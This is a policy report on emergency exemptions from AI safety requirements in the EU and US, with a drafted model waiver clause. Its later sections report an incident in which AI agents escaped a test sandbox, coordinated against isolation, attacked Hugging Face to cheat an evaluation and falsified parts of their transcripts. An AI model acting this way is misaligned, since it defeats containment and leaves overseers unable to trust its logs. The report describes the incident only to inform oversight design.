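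After granting an authorisation, the regulator must inform the European Commission and the other member states, though it can leave out sensitive police data. If neither the Commission nor any member state objects within 15 calendar days, the authorisation counts as justified. If one does, the Commission consults the country and the companies involved and decides whether the authorisation is justified. If it isn't, the regulator must withdraw it. Reviewing an authorisation after it is granted makes sense in a crisis, but a dangerous system could do its damage within those 15 days.

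Article 46 covers only the conformity assessment of high-risk systems. The act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and reduce the large-scale risks those models pose. Article 46 doesn't lift that requirement, so a developer would still have to check whether a model helps people make pathogens. For AI in medical devices and some other regulated products, only the emergency exceptions in those products' own laws apply.

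### An exemption that arrived before its rule

Article 46 has applied since 2 August 2026, but there is almost nothing for it to suspend yet because most of the duties it would lift are not yet in force. A few days before that date, the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments did not change Article 46.

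EU legislators justified the postponement without citing an emergency. They said the technical standards were late, member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities, and keeping the original date would have made compliance much more expensive. This resembles the underfunding of US disaster accounts, although the EU changed the rule openly, for everyone, and set new dates.

A transitional rule will probably exempt far more systems than Article 46. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A hiring tool that reaches the market in November 2027 could stay there for years. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, which is 2 August 2030.

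### Live facial recognition

Since February 2025 the EU has banned the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for three purposes:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- finding people suspected of certain serious crimes

Even then, the EU AI Act's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* requires a judge or an independent authority to approve each use beforehand.

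In an urgent case, the police may begin without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. The Commission's guidelines reserve starting without approval for cases where obtaining it first is "effectively and objectively impossible", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The police may also register the system late in an urgent case, but they must still assess its effects on fundamental rights. They can use these exceptions only if their country has passed its own law allowing such uses.

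The exception is the most tightly limited of the provisions for urgent use, because it has a fixed deadline and someone outside the police can refuse permission. The police must notify two national regulators of each use. Those regulators report every year to the Commission on how many requests the judges decided and with what result, and the Commission publishes totals. However, the act doesn't require the reports to count urgent cases separately, so they may not show how often the police used the system before asking for permission.

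The July amendments added bans to Article 5, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or that make material showing child abuse. They did not change the rules on facial recognition.

### Military and national security uses

The EU AI Act's largest exclusion covers AI systems that governments or companies supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it applies whether or not there is an emergency. *Recital 24* justifies it on the grounds that international law is the better framework for military force and that the EU treaties leave national security to each member state.

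If an army lends a military system to the police, even temporarily, the act applies and whoever uses the system should ensure that it complies. A developer that sells one product for both military and civilian purposes also has to follow the act. But an army can use a civilian system for defence without meeting the act's requirements.

The exclusion differs from a waiver because the duties never applied, so nobody has to declare anything, give reasons or set an end date. It is also riskier in one respect, because a government that finds Article 46 too slow could describe a project as national security instead, much as Congress used the emergency label for hurricane relief. This report has no evidence of a government doing this, and the rule for dual-purpose systems would still apply in some of these cases.

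### American civilian agencies

The most general US waiver covers the government's own use of AI. OMB memorandum M-25-21, issued on 3 April 2025, directs agencies to speed up their use of AI and manage its risks. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) lists appointing a chief AI officer among the memo's requirements. For "high-impact" uses, agencies must follow minimum practices such as testing before deployment, continued monitoring and human oversight. They had 365 days to document compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

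An agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of these practices for a particular system after finding in writing that following the requirement would increase risks overall or would unacceptably hinder critical operations. Neither ground requires an emergency. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* explains that the agency must track its waivers centrally, report them to OMB and release them publicly. Without a waiver, the agency must stop using a system that does not comply. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the previous administration's 2024 guidance also had a waiver process.

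Public release is a strength because outsiders can see which practices an agency has dropped. The weakness is that the chief AI officer, who decides on waivers, works for the agency that wants to use the system and is also supposed to remove barriers to AI under the same memorandum. A refusal therefore depends on the officer's willingness to slow down colleagues. OMB learns of a waiver only through the agency's report.

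M-25-21 does not cover national security systems. The Biden White House issued a separate framework for those in October 2024, which banned some uses and let chief AI officers waive the minimum practices for others. Within three months, President Trump had revoked the order that called for the framework and told officials to review everything done under that order, so it is unclear whether the framework is still in force.

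### The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board

On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since 2025. In it, the Department of War (2026) sets out a "wartime approach to blockers", telling its leaders to eliminate them and to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the official in charge of research and engineering and has "authority to waive non-statutory requirements".

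Hegseth's sentence about blockers is ambiguous. It refers to blockers "to" data sharing, authorisations to operate (the security approvals software needs before it runs on a military network), testing, certification and contracting. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth counts testing rules among the blockers, but the sentence could also be an order to remove obstacles to testing. On either reading, the board can waive testing rules, provided they are non-statutory.

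A requirement is non-statutory if it comes from the department's directives and manuals rather than an act of Congress. Courtney (2026) notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that one of these manuals, on AI testing, requires the government to test a model on data that the contractor did not use for training. Otherwise the model may score well because its training data included the answers, and then fail in the field. As written, the board's power would let it waive that requirement for any project.

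The strategy gives no criteria for granting a waiver and no limit on how long one can last. It also doesn't require the board to record or explain its decisions. By contrast, an official who refuses a data request from the department's AI office has to justify the refusal within seven days. The monthly reports that Hegseth ordered measure how fast projects deploy AI, but the strategy doesn't require them to list the tests that a project skipped. There appears to be no public record of any waiver the board has granted, so it is unclear how often the board has used this power or whether it has ever waived a safety test.

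This "wartime" power fits OMB's five conditions for emergency spending poorly. Officials can argue that faster adoption is necessary and urgent. But competition in military AI did not arise suddenly, and Hegseth foresaw it, since he wrote a strategy about it. He also writes that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future", so a power justified by that competition has no natural end, much like the Campbell coal plant orders.

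### The case for speed

Hegseth argues that the United States must build on its lead over its adversaries, that commercial models improve very quickly, and that soldiers should not have to work with models that are months or years old. He concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a speech three days after signing the strategy, he called barriers to testing and data sharing "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Emil Michael, the under secretary whose office runs the board, complained that the department had "historically not deployed AI to its full potential", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

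Some existing rules seem wasteful. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, reports that security authorisations routinely take three to six months or longer in all three services he studied. If the Air Force had certified a model that predicts when aircraft engines need maintenance, and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers would start from the beginning, with no duty to read the Air Force's results. Waiving part of a duplicate test may reduce safety only slightly.

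But the strategy also makes waivers a routine need. It requires the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The approval process takes at least three months, so nearly every new model will need a faster route. Some may be able to reuse an approval from another part of the department, which the strategy encourages. The rest will need a waiver or a new process. The board meets only once a month and can hardly examine each model in time, so it may waive requirements for whole classes of models.

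Courtney himself objects that the board reacts to problems case by case and creates no standing route to approval. He proposes tiered certification, so that one service could adopt a model another has approved without starting the approval process from scratch. This would address the same delays by changing the rule for everyone. Without such a change, waivers could become routine, as they did for summer petrol.

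### What the board cannot waive

The board cannot waive requirements set by statute, so Congress can protect a requirement by writing it into law. Three weeks before Hegseth signed the strategy, Congress had set some requirements in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. According to Courtney, the act gave the department 180 days to write a policy on AI security and governance. It also ordered a team to develop a framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards, testing procedures and principles for ethical use.

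This protection may be weaker than it seems, because the act requires the department to write the framework but the department's own officials decide which tests go into it. The board clearly cannot waive the duty to have a framework, but it might be able to waive a particular test, since that test would arguably be department policy rather than a statutory requirement. Congress could remove the doubt by writing the most important tests into the statute, as it has long done for major weapons programmes, which generally cannot enter full production before they complete operational testing.

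*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary from George Washington University's law school, criticises the strategy most directly, arguing that it turns governance from a baseline into a "negotiable exception". It adds that the department is losing procurement staff through retirements, buyouts and job cuts, which leaves fewer people to make the judgements the strategy requires. It predicts that as the workforce shrinks, the department's capacity for oversight will fall further behind its power to waive requirements.

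The department could argue, largely correctly, that the board adds little legal power because the department has always been free to rewrite its own manuals. But a rewritten manual applies to everyone and can be read by others, while a waiver changes the rules for one project and may leave no record. The point about staff is harder to answer, because deciding whether a project can safely skip a test takes much of the same expertise as running the test.

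An older Pentagon rule has a more specific waiver. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. The deputy secretary may waive that review only for an urgent military need, so one person is accountable for each waiver. Congress has separately required yearly reports on the approval of such weapons. However, the directive is non-statutory, and the January strategy makes no exception for it. Read literally, the strategy would let the board waive the same review without finding an urgent need.

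### Limits set by AI companies

The strategy also targets restrictions set by developers. It tells the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 180 days to add an "any lawful use" clause to contracts for AI services. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's guide for contractors, warns that this may conflict with commercial developers' safety guardrails and acceptable-use policies.

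The conflict became public in February 2026. Anthropic refused to let the department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the department had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove these safeguards. That law, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president make companies give priority to national defence orders without first declaring an emergency. It is doubtful whether the law could also make a company change how its product works. The department instead labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

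Anthropic's limits were terms of business, not legal duties, so the dispute was not strictly about suspending an AI safety requirement. It still matters to anyone drafting such a requirement, because a narrow waiver clause would protect less than it appears to if the government could use a production law to obtain the same model without its safeguards.

### State governors

California's and New York's laws on advanced AI could both be suspended under much older general emergency statutes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

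During a state of emergency, California's governor may suspend any "regulatory statute" after declaring that strict compliance would "prevent, hinder, or delay" efforts to deal with the emergency. SB 53 very probably counts as a regulatory statute. The suspension can last until the governor or the legislature ends the emergency. California's Covid-19 emergency lasted almost three years.

New York's governor can suspend all or part of any state statute in a disaster emergency on a similar ground, but with more conditions. The order must name the statute and depart from it as little as possible. It lasts at most 30 days, but the governor can renew it for 30 days at a time. The legislature can cancel it by resolution. The record of fuel waivers and power plant orders suggests that requiring the order to name the statute may be more useful than the 30-day limit, because the public at least learns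 what has changed.

A governor would struggle to justify suspending most of either AI law. Publishing a safety framework does not slow the response to a wildfire or a flood, and neither state makes a developer wait for official approval before releasing a model. A governor would be most likely to suspend the deadlines for reporting incidents. During a large cyberattack, a developer might ask for more time because its engineers were busy, but that is also when the state would most need to know whether an AI model had contributed to the attack.

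Even without an emergency, SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer. If a Pentagon contract required something SB 53 forbids, the contract would prevail without any decision by the governor.

### How the provisions compare

| Provision | Who decides | Ground | Time limit | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 46 | National regulator; Commission can overrule | Exceptional public security, health, environmental or infrastructure reasons | While the assessment is under way | Notice to the Commission and all member states |
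| EU, urgent facial recognition | Police first, then a judge or independent authority | Urgency, within three permitted purposes | Request for approval within 24 hours | Notice of each use; yearly public totals |
| EU, military exclusion | No decision needed | Military, defence or national security purpose | None | None required |
| US civilian agencies, M-25-21 | The agency's chief AI officer | Requirement would raise overall risk or hinder critical operations | Until revoked | Public release and report to OMB |
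| Pentagon, Directive 3000.09 | Deputy secretary | Urgent military need | None fixed | Yearly reports to Congress on approvals |
| Pentagon, Barrier Removal Board | The board | None stated | None stated | None required |
| California emergency law | Governor | Compliance would hinder the emergency response | End of the emergency | Public order |
| New York emergency law | Governor | Compliance would hinder the disaster response | 30 days, renewable | Public order naming the statute |

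These provisions would work differently from one another in the earlier example of a cyberattack on the power grid, if officials wanted to use an unassessed AI system for the repairs by morning. Once the EU's high-risk duties apply, a civil protection authority could start using the system at once and request authorisation afterwards, while a private grid company would have to wait for the regulator's approval. An American civilian agency would need a written finding from its own chief AI officer, who could probably produce one overnight.

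Engineers at a military base would have to wait for the Barrier Removal Board's next monthly meeting, unless the board referred the problem to the deputy secretary for a faster decision. Although the board has the broadest power and a wartime justification, its schedule suits routine requests better than a crisis.

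## Should AI safety requirements have an emergency exemption?

AI safety requirements should probably have an emergency exemption, but only a narrow one. In a crisis, officials could reasonably waive some paperwork and waiting periods, while tests for catastrophic risks and duties to keep a model contained stay in force. The history of emergency spending is evidence of the drawbacks of a loose exemption, which is a good reason to distrust anything broader. That history can't settle the question alone, because it doesn't show how much good an AI exemption might do.

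### The argument from the budget precedent

The argument is an inference from budget history, with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Exemptions that are easy to invoke and cost nothing to use tend to spread.
2. Suspending an AI safety requirement would be similarly easy and tempting.
3. The harm could be graver than overspending and harder to undo.
4. An AI exemption should therefore be tightly guarded or absent.

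American budget history supports the claim that such exemptions spread, since Congress first applied the emergency label to wars and storms and later applied it to prison costs. But exemptions don't spread only because they are easy and free to use. The Energy Department's power orders of January 2026 were just as easy to issue, and they ended within weeks. Swiss law makes emergency spending costly, yet Switzerland was still using its exemption for refugees from Ukraine four years after Russia's invasion. An easy exemption seems to spread mainly when the pressure behind it lasts, or when somebody gains from each renewal.

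Emergency powers can also grow without anyone misusing them. The Defense Production Act originally served only military production. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) describes how Congress has repeatedly widened the act's definition of "national defense", which now includes energy production, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. During the pandemic, the government used the act to order face masks and ventilators. Each step may have been sensible, but legislators could likewise widen a careful definition of an emergency in an AI law.

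How easily officials could suspend an AI requirement depends on the drafting. European police who start using live facial recognition in an urgent case must request approval within 24 hours, while the Pentagon's waiver board can grant a waiver without a stated reason. The main reason to seek a waiver is easier to predict. An essay from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, argues that AI will sharply reduce the cost of complying with regulation, because much of the work is compiling and summarising information. It adds that AI may not shorten a required wait of several months before a developer distributes a model (LawAI 2026). As paperwork gets cheaper, avoiding delay will become the main reason to seek a waiver, and delay matters most in a crisis. This remains a forecast, since most of the provisions that would allow such waivers are new.

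The claim about graver harm holds for only some requirements. Releasing a model that can help a novice make a pathogen could kill many people, but publishing a routine report a week late would probably harm nobody. Refusing a waiver can also do irreversible harm, for example if people die in a blackout that an untested model would have shortened.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also needs a premise about benefits, because an exemption that saved many lives and was seldom abused would be worth having despite some drift. The benefit should be measured by how much better the untested model would do than the best model that has already passed its tests. Suppose engineers would restore power in 30 hours with the tested model and in 24 with the untested one. The waiver would then restore power 6 hours sooner. If only the untested model can do the job, the case for a waiver is much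 stronger.

### How an AI waiver differs from emergency spending

Congress uses the emergency label to exempt itself from its own budget limits. An AI waiver would usually exempt a company or an agency, and someone else could decide whether to grant it. That separation should help prevent misuse, because a regulator gains less from granting a waiver than Congress gains from extra room under a spending cap. A developer that has paid for a safety test also has a reason to object when the regulator excuses a rival. But the company that receives a waiver gets most of the benefit while everyone bears the risk, so it has more reason to lobby than the public has to resist. The separation also disappears when an agency waives its own rules, as American agencies already can.

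A later Congress can repay borrowed money, with interest, but nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) once other people have copies. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can still withdraw the model. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI (2026) then deactivated and encrypted an internal prototype that had taken part. Switching off a model stops it from doing further harm but does not undo what it has already done. A waiver is therefore less risky for a model kept on the developer's servers than for one whose weights anyone can download, and a law could treat the two differently.

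Overspending also appears in public accounts, while the added risk from an untested model can stay hidden. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July. By then Hugging Face had already published an account of the attack. The evaluator METR later examined the agents' transcripts, which record their actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated. An auditor who counted waivers and read the logs could therefore still underestimate the danger.

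The last difference is that an AI system may cause the crisis that leads officials to suspend AI rules, whereas emergency spending doesn't cause hurricanes. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind it. A government that wanted a leading developer's help with the defence that week might have exempted OpenAI from its testing duties, even though an OpenAI model could have been responsible.

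### The case for an exemption: the PHP flaws

Defenders may urgently need a model that the rules do not yet allow them to use. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites, released emergency patches for two flaws that let an outsider run code on almost any server using it. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A Google team says it found both flaws independently some weeks later. Before the patches were ready, the EU's and Britain's cybersecurity agencies advised organisations to take systems offline.

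Attackers were moving quickly too. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patches, and says mass activity began soon after their release. A patch can help attackers, who study it to learn what it fixes. In July, attackers were using a flaw in WordPress, a popular program for building websites, about 90 minutes after its patch came out, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*.

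Suppose only a new model could have found the PHP flaw, and the law had held that model back for a six-week test. If everything else had kept the same pace, the patches would have arrived on 2 December instead of 21 October, and attackers would have had 46 days before the patches instead of four. This assumes the attackers found the flaw themselves. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, thinks they may instead have stolen the details from the people preparing the patches. In that case, a later discovery would have delayed the attacks too.

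In reality, no government suspended a legal AI safety requirement, and nobody needed one to. Calif used only generally available models and no special tools, and thought that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. Waiving an AI test would not have sped up the slow steps, which were months of private coordination with large web hosts and then updating a very large number of servers.

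The flaws also only partly meet the budget definition of an emergency. The working attack was sudden, but Whittaker notes that researchers had found several of the bugs in 2024 and that maintainers left them alone because nobody could exploit them. Some of the urgency came from leaks, which TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) blames for turning a routine patch into a scramble. Whittaker thinks secrecy largely held, and no initial wave of mass hacking followed. By December, Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) was asking whether the industry had overreacted. An official deciding on a waiver on 20 October could not have known how the episode would end, and would have found it hard to refuse.

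A separate argument for an exemption is that people break or repeal a rule that allows no lawful exceptions. Hugging Face's defenders faced a similar limit in July, when they wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, which meant submitting real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the leading commercial models blocked these requests because their safety guardrails could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, which Fortune (2026) describes as a Chinese-built open-source model, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

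Although the guardrails were company policy, a legal limit would give defenders the same reason to look for another model, which might have weaker safeguards. Repeal is also a real possibility, since Germany amended its constitution after a court strictly enforced its debt limit. But the German limit already had an emergency exemption, so adding one doesn't always relieve the pressure for repeal.

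Hugging Face drew a milder conclusion. It wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other defenders to vet a capable model before they need it. OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and added Hugging Face to it after the attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* describes the programme as combining advanced capabilities with additional safeguards, monitoring and verification. If governments approved defenders and models in advance in the same way, they would need fewer waivers in a crisis, and people would have time to do the checks properly.

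### The case against: OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Tests and safeguards matter most when people are in a hurry and confident they can manage without them. The break-in at Hugging Face is an example of overconfidence but not of haste, because it began during a routine evaluation.

To find the limit of its models' ability to attack computer systems, OpenAI ran them without the filters that normally stop them from pursuing high-risk cyber activity. It relied on isolation instead. The agents could install software packages through an internal service but could not reach the internet directly. The agents found an unknown flaw in that service, got out and attacked Hugging Face for information that would help them cheat on the evaluation. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Agents joined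 despite recognising that it was outside their assigned task.

OpenAI had a good reason to remove one safeguard and thought another would be enough. An official who let engineers use an untested model on a damaged power grid would make a similar judgement, with much less time to check it. OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" and willing to go to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. This suggests that an agent told to restore power to one city might break into systems that nobody had authorised it to touch.

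No government had suspended a legal requirement in this case either. The harm came from a test, so the break-in doesn't show that more testing would have prevented it. It is better evidence for requiring precautions around tests, such as isolating a model, monitoring it and being able to shut it down. These precautions take little time once they are in place, and they matter more when other checks are missing. An emergency exemption should therefore keep them in force.

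GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July attack with its refusals reduced, and a month later it helped Calif find the PHP flaw. A model's ability to attack computers also makes it useful to defenders, so deciding how to safeguard and supervise it may matter as much as deciding whether to use it.

### Four positions

The positions differ on what they would allow if the power grid were attacked while a new model was still in its six-week test.

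| Position | A routine report due that day | The six-week test | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Still due | Still required | Officials break or repeal the rule |
| Paperwork and waiting periods only | Can come later | Still required | Little help if only the untested model would work |
| Broad exemption with safeguards | Can come later | Officials can waive it | Safeguards weaken with repeated use |
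| Break the rule openly, seek approval later | Still due by law | Still required by law, but officials may defy it | Approval or punishment comes after the harm |

**No exemption** leaves officials without a waiver power that could drift beyond emergencies. Developers who expect no relief also have more reason to test early. Engineers could still use any model that had passed its tests, which was enough for PHP. The legislature could still change the law in a long crisis, though perhaps not immediately. This position is most convincing for a short list of requirements whose breach could kill thousands of people. It is much less convincing for a long rulebook, because officials would soon face a case where obeying a minor rule was absurd.

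The law professor Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, calls the equivalent view in constitutional law "business as usual". One charge Gross discusses is that this view is hypocritical, because a government may claim to follow the ordinary rules in a crisis while quietly breaking them.

**An exemption for paperwork and waiting periods** would let a developer publish documents late or skip a fixed delay between finishing its tests and releasing a model, but it would not let the developer skip the tests. This gives up little safety and removes some of the more absurd cases. US emergency exemptions for truckers moved in this direction in 2023, when regional declarations stopped lifting rules such as brake inspections.

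The boundary is hard to draw because some waiting periods protect people, for instance by giving web hosts time to install patches before a model that can find the same flaws becomes public. Some paperwork also matters more in a crisis. If an AI system may have caused an attack, the government needs reports of serious incidents, so the exemption should leave that reporting requirement in place or allow a delay of only a few hours. And because tests also take time, developers would be tempted to describe part of a six-week test as a waiting period. The law would therefore have to name each delay that officials may lift.

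**A broad exemption with safeguards** would let officials waive any requirement, including a test, with conditions such as outside approval and an end date. It is the only one of the four options that offers a lawful way to use the untested model on the grid. It suits a crisis in which the new model is far better than the tested ones and many lives depend on the difference. But somebody outside the developer would have to judge the model within hours, and the argument for the exemption fails if nobody can.

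Legislators might try to restrict a broad exemption to defence agencies or critical infrastructure. Gross doubts that such boundaries hold, arguing that sweeping powers used in Northern Ireland, such as limits on a suspect's right to silence, later spread to Britain itself. Formal notice didn't make British emergency powers brief either. From 1971 the United Kingdom almost continuously claimed an exception from some of its duties under the European Convention on Human Rights because of the conflict in Northern Ireland. It withdrew the claim in February 2001, then declared a new emergency that November, after the attacks of September 11. This is evidence that emergency powers can last and spread even when the threats are real.

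Gross's own proposal is to **break the rule openly**. An official who sees no lawful way to deal with a grave crisis acts illegally, admits it, and lets the public or its representatives approve or punish the act afterwards. The law doesn't change, so later officials gain no standing power to stretch. Gross explains that acting outside the law is riskier because officials cannot be sure of approval. He concedes that doing so "may be a little wrong", but thinks it can preserve the legal order as a whole.

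The idea has some appeal for the rarest cases, but it would work poorly for AI. Gross writes about wars, rebellions and terrorism and sets aside economic crises and natural disasters, so his proposal would cover few AI waivers. It also relies on an official who answers to the public. Using an untested model would usually require a company's cooperation, and its lawyers might refuse without a legal guarantee. If legislators routinely approved such acts, officials would lose the uncertainty that restrains them. The most serious problem is that the threat of later punishment doesn't stop an official who honestly overlooks a small chance of disaster, and a later vote cannot undo the release of a model's weights.

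Of the four options, the paperwork exemption seems the best default, together with models and defenders that governments have approved in advance. It can be combined with a strict list of tests that allows no exemption. Whether to add a broader exemption depends mainly on how often an untested model would do something vital that a tested one could not, and on whether an outside assessor could spot a dangerous model in time. Nobody yet knows either of these well. If such cases turned out to be common and assessors could spot dangerous models in time, there would be a strong case for waiving tests, with safeguards in place.

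### Should emergency powers tighten AI duties instead?

The four positions concern how far, if at all, an emergency should relax the rules. If AI systems are the source of the danger, a government may instead need power to tighten the rules, for example by making developers report what their models are doing or by pausing a release. By late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI responded by calling for four measures to be in place before the next major incident: mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate, more visibility into how companies use models internally, and defined powers for the government to respond.

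American law already contains some powers of this kind. In 2023 President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to order developers of powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump later revoked the order. Bullock and colleagues also list a section of the Communications Act of 1934 that lets the government seize or shut down electronic devices in a national emergency. It might cover computers and servers, though they thought it unlikely to be used for this purpose. They warn that the executive should not normally create a comprehensive licensing programme without Congress.

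Emergency duties can drift from their original purpose, just as emergency exemptions can. Biden used one law to obtain safety reports, and Anthropic says the Pentagon threatened to use the same law against the company's safeguards. A vague power over AI developers can therefore be used to strengthen or weaken safeguards, depending on who holds office. An order to pause a model can also do harm if a hospital or grid operator depends on the model.

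However, wrongly waiving a test is harder to correct than wrongly pausing a release. Officials can lift a mistaken pause a week later, usually with only time and money lost, but a mistaken waiver may release a dangerous model that can't be recalled. A law could therefore reasonably let officials tighten safety requirements temporarily on weaker evidence than they would need to waive them.

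## How could an AI exemption be kept from becoming routine?

The best protection is probably to make each waiver narrow, leave the decision to someone who doesn't benefit from the waiver, and close the easier ways around the rule. A later legislature could still remove these limits however they are worded, but good wording can force it to do so openly.

The model clause below is invented, and assumes a country whose law requires a six-week test before anyone outside the developer uses a large AI model. Its parts come from budget rules, other safety waivers and recent bills. Applying them together to AI is an inference, and no American bill appears to combine them.

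1. **Trigger:** The regulator may postpone a safety duty only if the duty blocks a specific action needed to prevent deaths, serious injuries or the loss of an essential service, and no tested system can do the job well enough.
2. **Scope:** Each waiver names the system, its users, their task and the postponed duty.
3. **Floor:** No waiver lifts the duties to report incidents, secure the model's weights, monitor its use and keep the ability to shut it down. No waiver allows public release.
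4. **Decision:** The body handling the emergency applies, and the regulator decides. In extreme urgency, the regulator's duty officer may allow 72 hours of use, but only once on the same facts.
5. **Price:** The developer must finish the postponed test within 60 days of first use, or use stops. If the system fails the test, use stops at once.
6. **Duration:** The waiver ends when the need ends, and after 60 days at the latest. Only the legislature can renew it, for 60 days at a time and with growing majorities. Later versions of a system used for the same task share the same 60 days.
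7. **Publication:** The regulator publishes each waiver within a week. It may hold back secret details for a year, but the waiver still appears in a public count.
8. **Other routes:** Officials may not postpone these duties under any other law unless that law names this clause.

The clause postpones tests only for supervised use by named people. A legislature that prefers the safer default could keep the same structure but let officials postpone only paperwork and waiting periods.

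The closest published text is section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It lets the commerce secretary temporarily suspend an AI model rather than a safety rule, but several of its limits on that power would also suit waivers of safety rules.

### A specific need and a named system

A general declaration of emergency is a poor trigger for an AI exemption because an emergency can exist even when the safety rule isn't hindering anyone. Diamond describes how President Trump used the national energy emergency to lift limits on his power to direct investment under the Defense Production Act. The act's only condition for lifting them is a declared national emergency, so a court has almost nothing to check. Declarations are also easy to make. Diamond calculates that, excluding orders under the main sanctions law, Trump is on course to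 issue six and a half times as many emergency orders as were issued in the average presidential term this century.

Under the model clause, applicants would have to explain what they want to do, how the test prevents it and why a tested model would not be good enough. They would not qualify by citing only rivalry with another country, because that doesn't identify an action the test prevents.

The law should not list the crises that qualify. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that an influenza pandemic topped the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading Covid-19. A list of AI emergencies could easily miss the next one in the same way.

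However, an official can easily claim a specific need, and the claim is hard to disprove during a crisis. The official can always say that the tested model is too weak. The regulator could ask for evidence, such as the results of a day's work with that model, but the applicant may not have time to collect it.

The limits on scope keep a waiver from lifting more requirements than the crisis makes necessary, as happened when emergency declarations excused truck drivers from brake inspections. A suspension order under the FRONTIER Act must also identify the developer and the model, and it normally covers modified versions of that model, which is a cautious rule for a suspension. A waiver should exclude modified versions, because covering them would let people use a system that nobody had considered.

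Naming every user could be slow if an attack hit hundreds of companies at once. The regulator could keep a list and add users who submit a short application. But narrow waivers can multiply, and fifty of them might together amount to a broad exemption.

### Duties that always stay in force

The floor keeps a few precautions in force even when officials postpone a test. Most of these already appear in laws or proposals:

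- **Incident reports:** California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).
- **Security of the weights:** Nearly all the rules for advanced AI compared in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from a Washington think tank, require measures such as protecting model weights from unauthorised access.
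- **Ability to shut down:** A House bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would make leading companies build the technical means to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

The armed forces have the best objection to this part. An enemy might find and use a remote off switch, and a unit that has lost its connection could not receive the shutdown signal. The clause therefore requires only that a responsible person can shut the system down, and that person could be the unit's commander.

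More generally, a duty to monitor a model doesn't guarantee that the monitoring works, as the falsified transcripts from OpenAI's agents suggest.

### One body asks and another approves

An official who can approve their own request has little reason to refuse it. The law professor Bruce Ackerman found a solution in the Roman Republic, where the two consuls could appoint a dictator in a crisis but could never choose themselves. This gave them good reason to resist appointing one unless the need was real. A dictator served for at most six months, with no renewal. According to Ackerman, Rome named about ninety dictators over three centuries, and none broke that limit.

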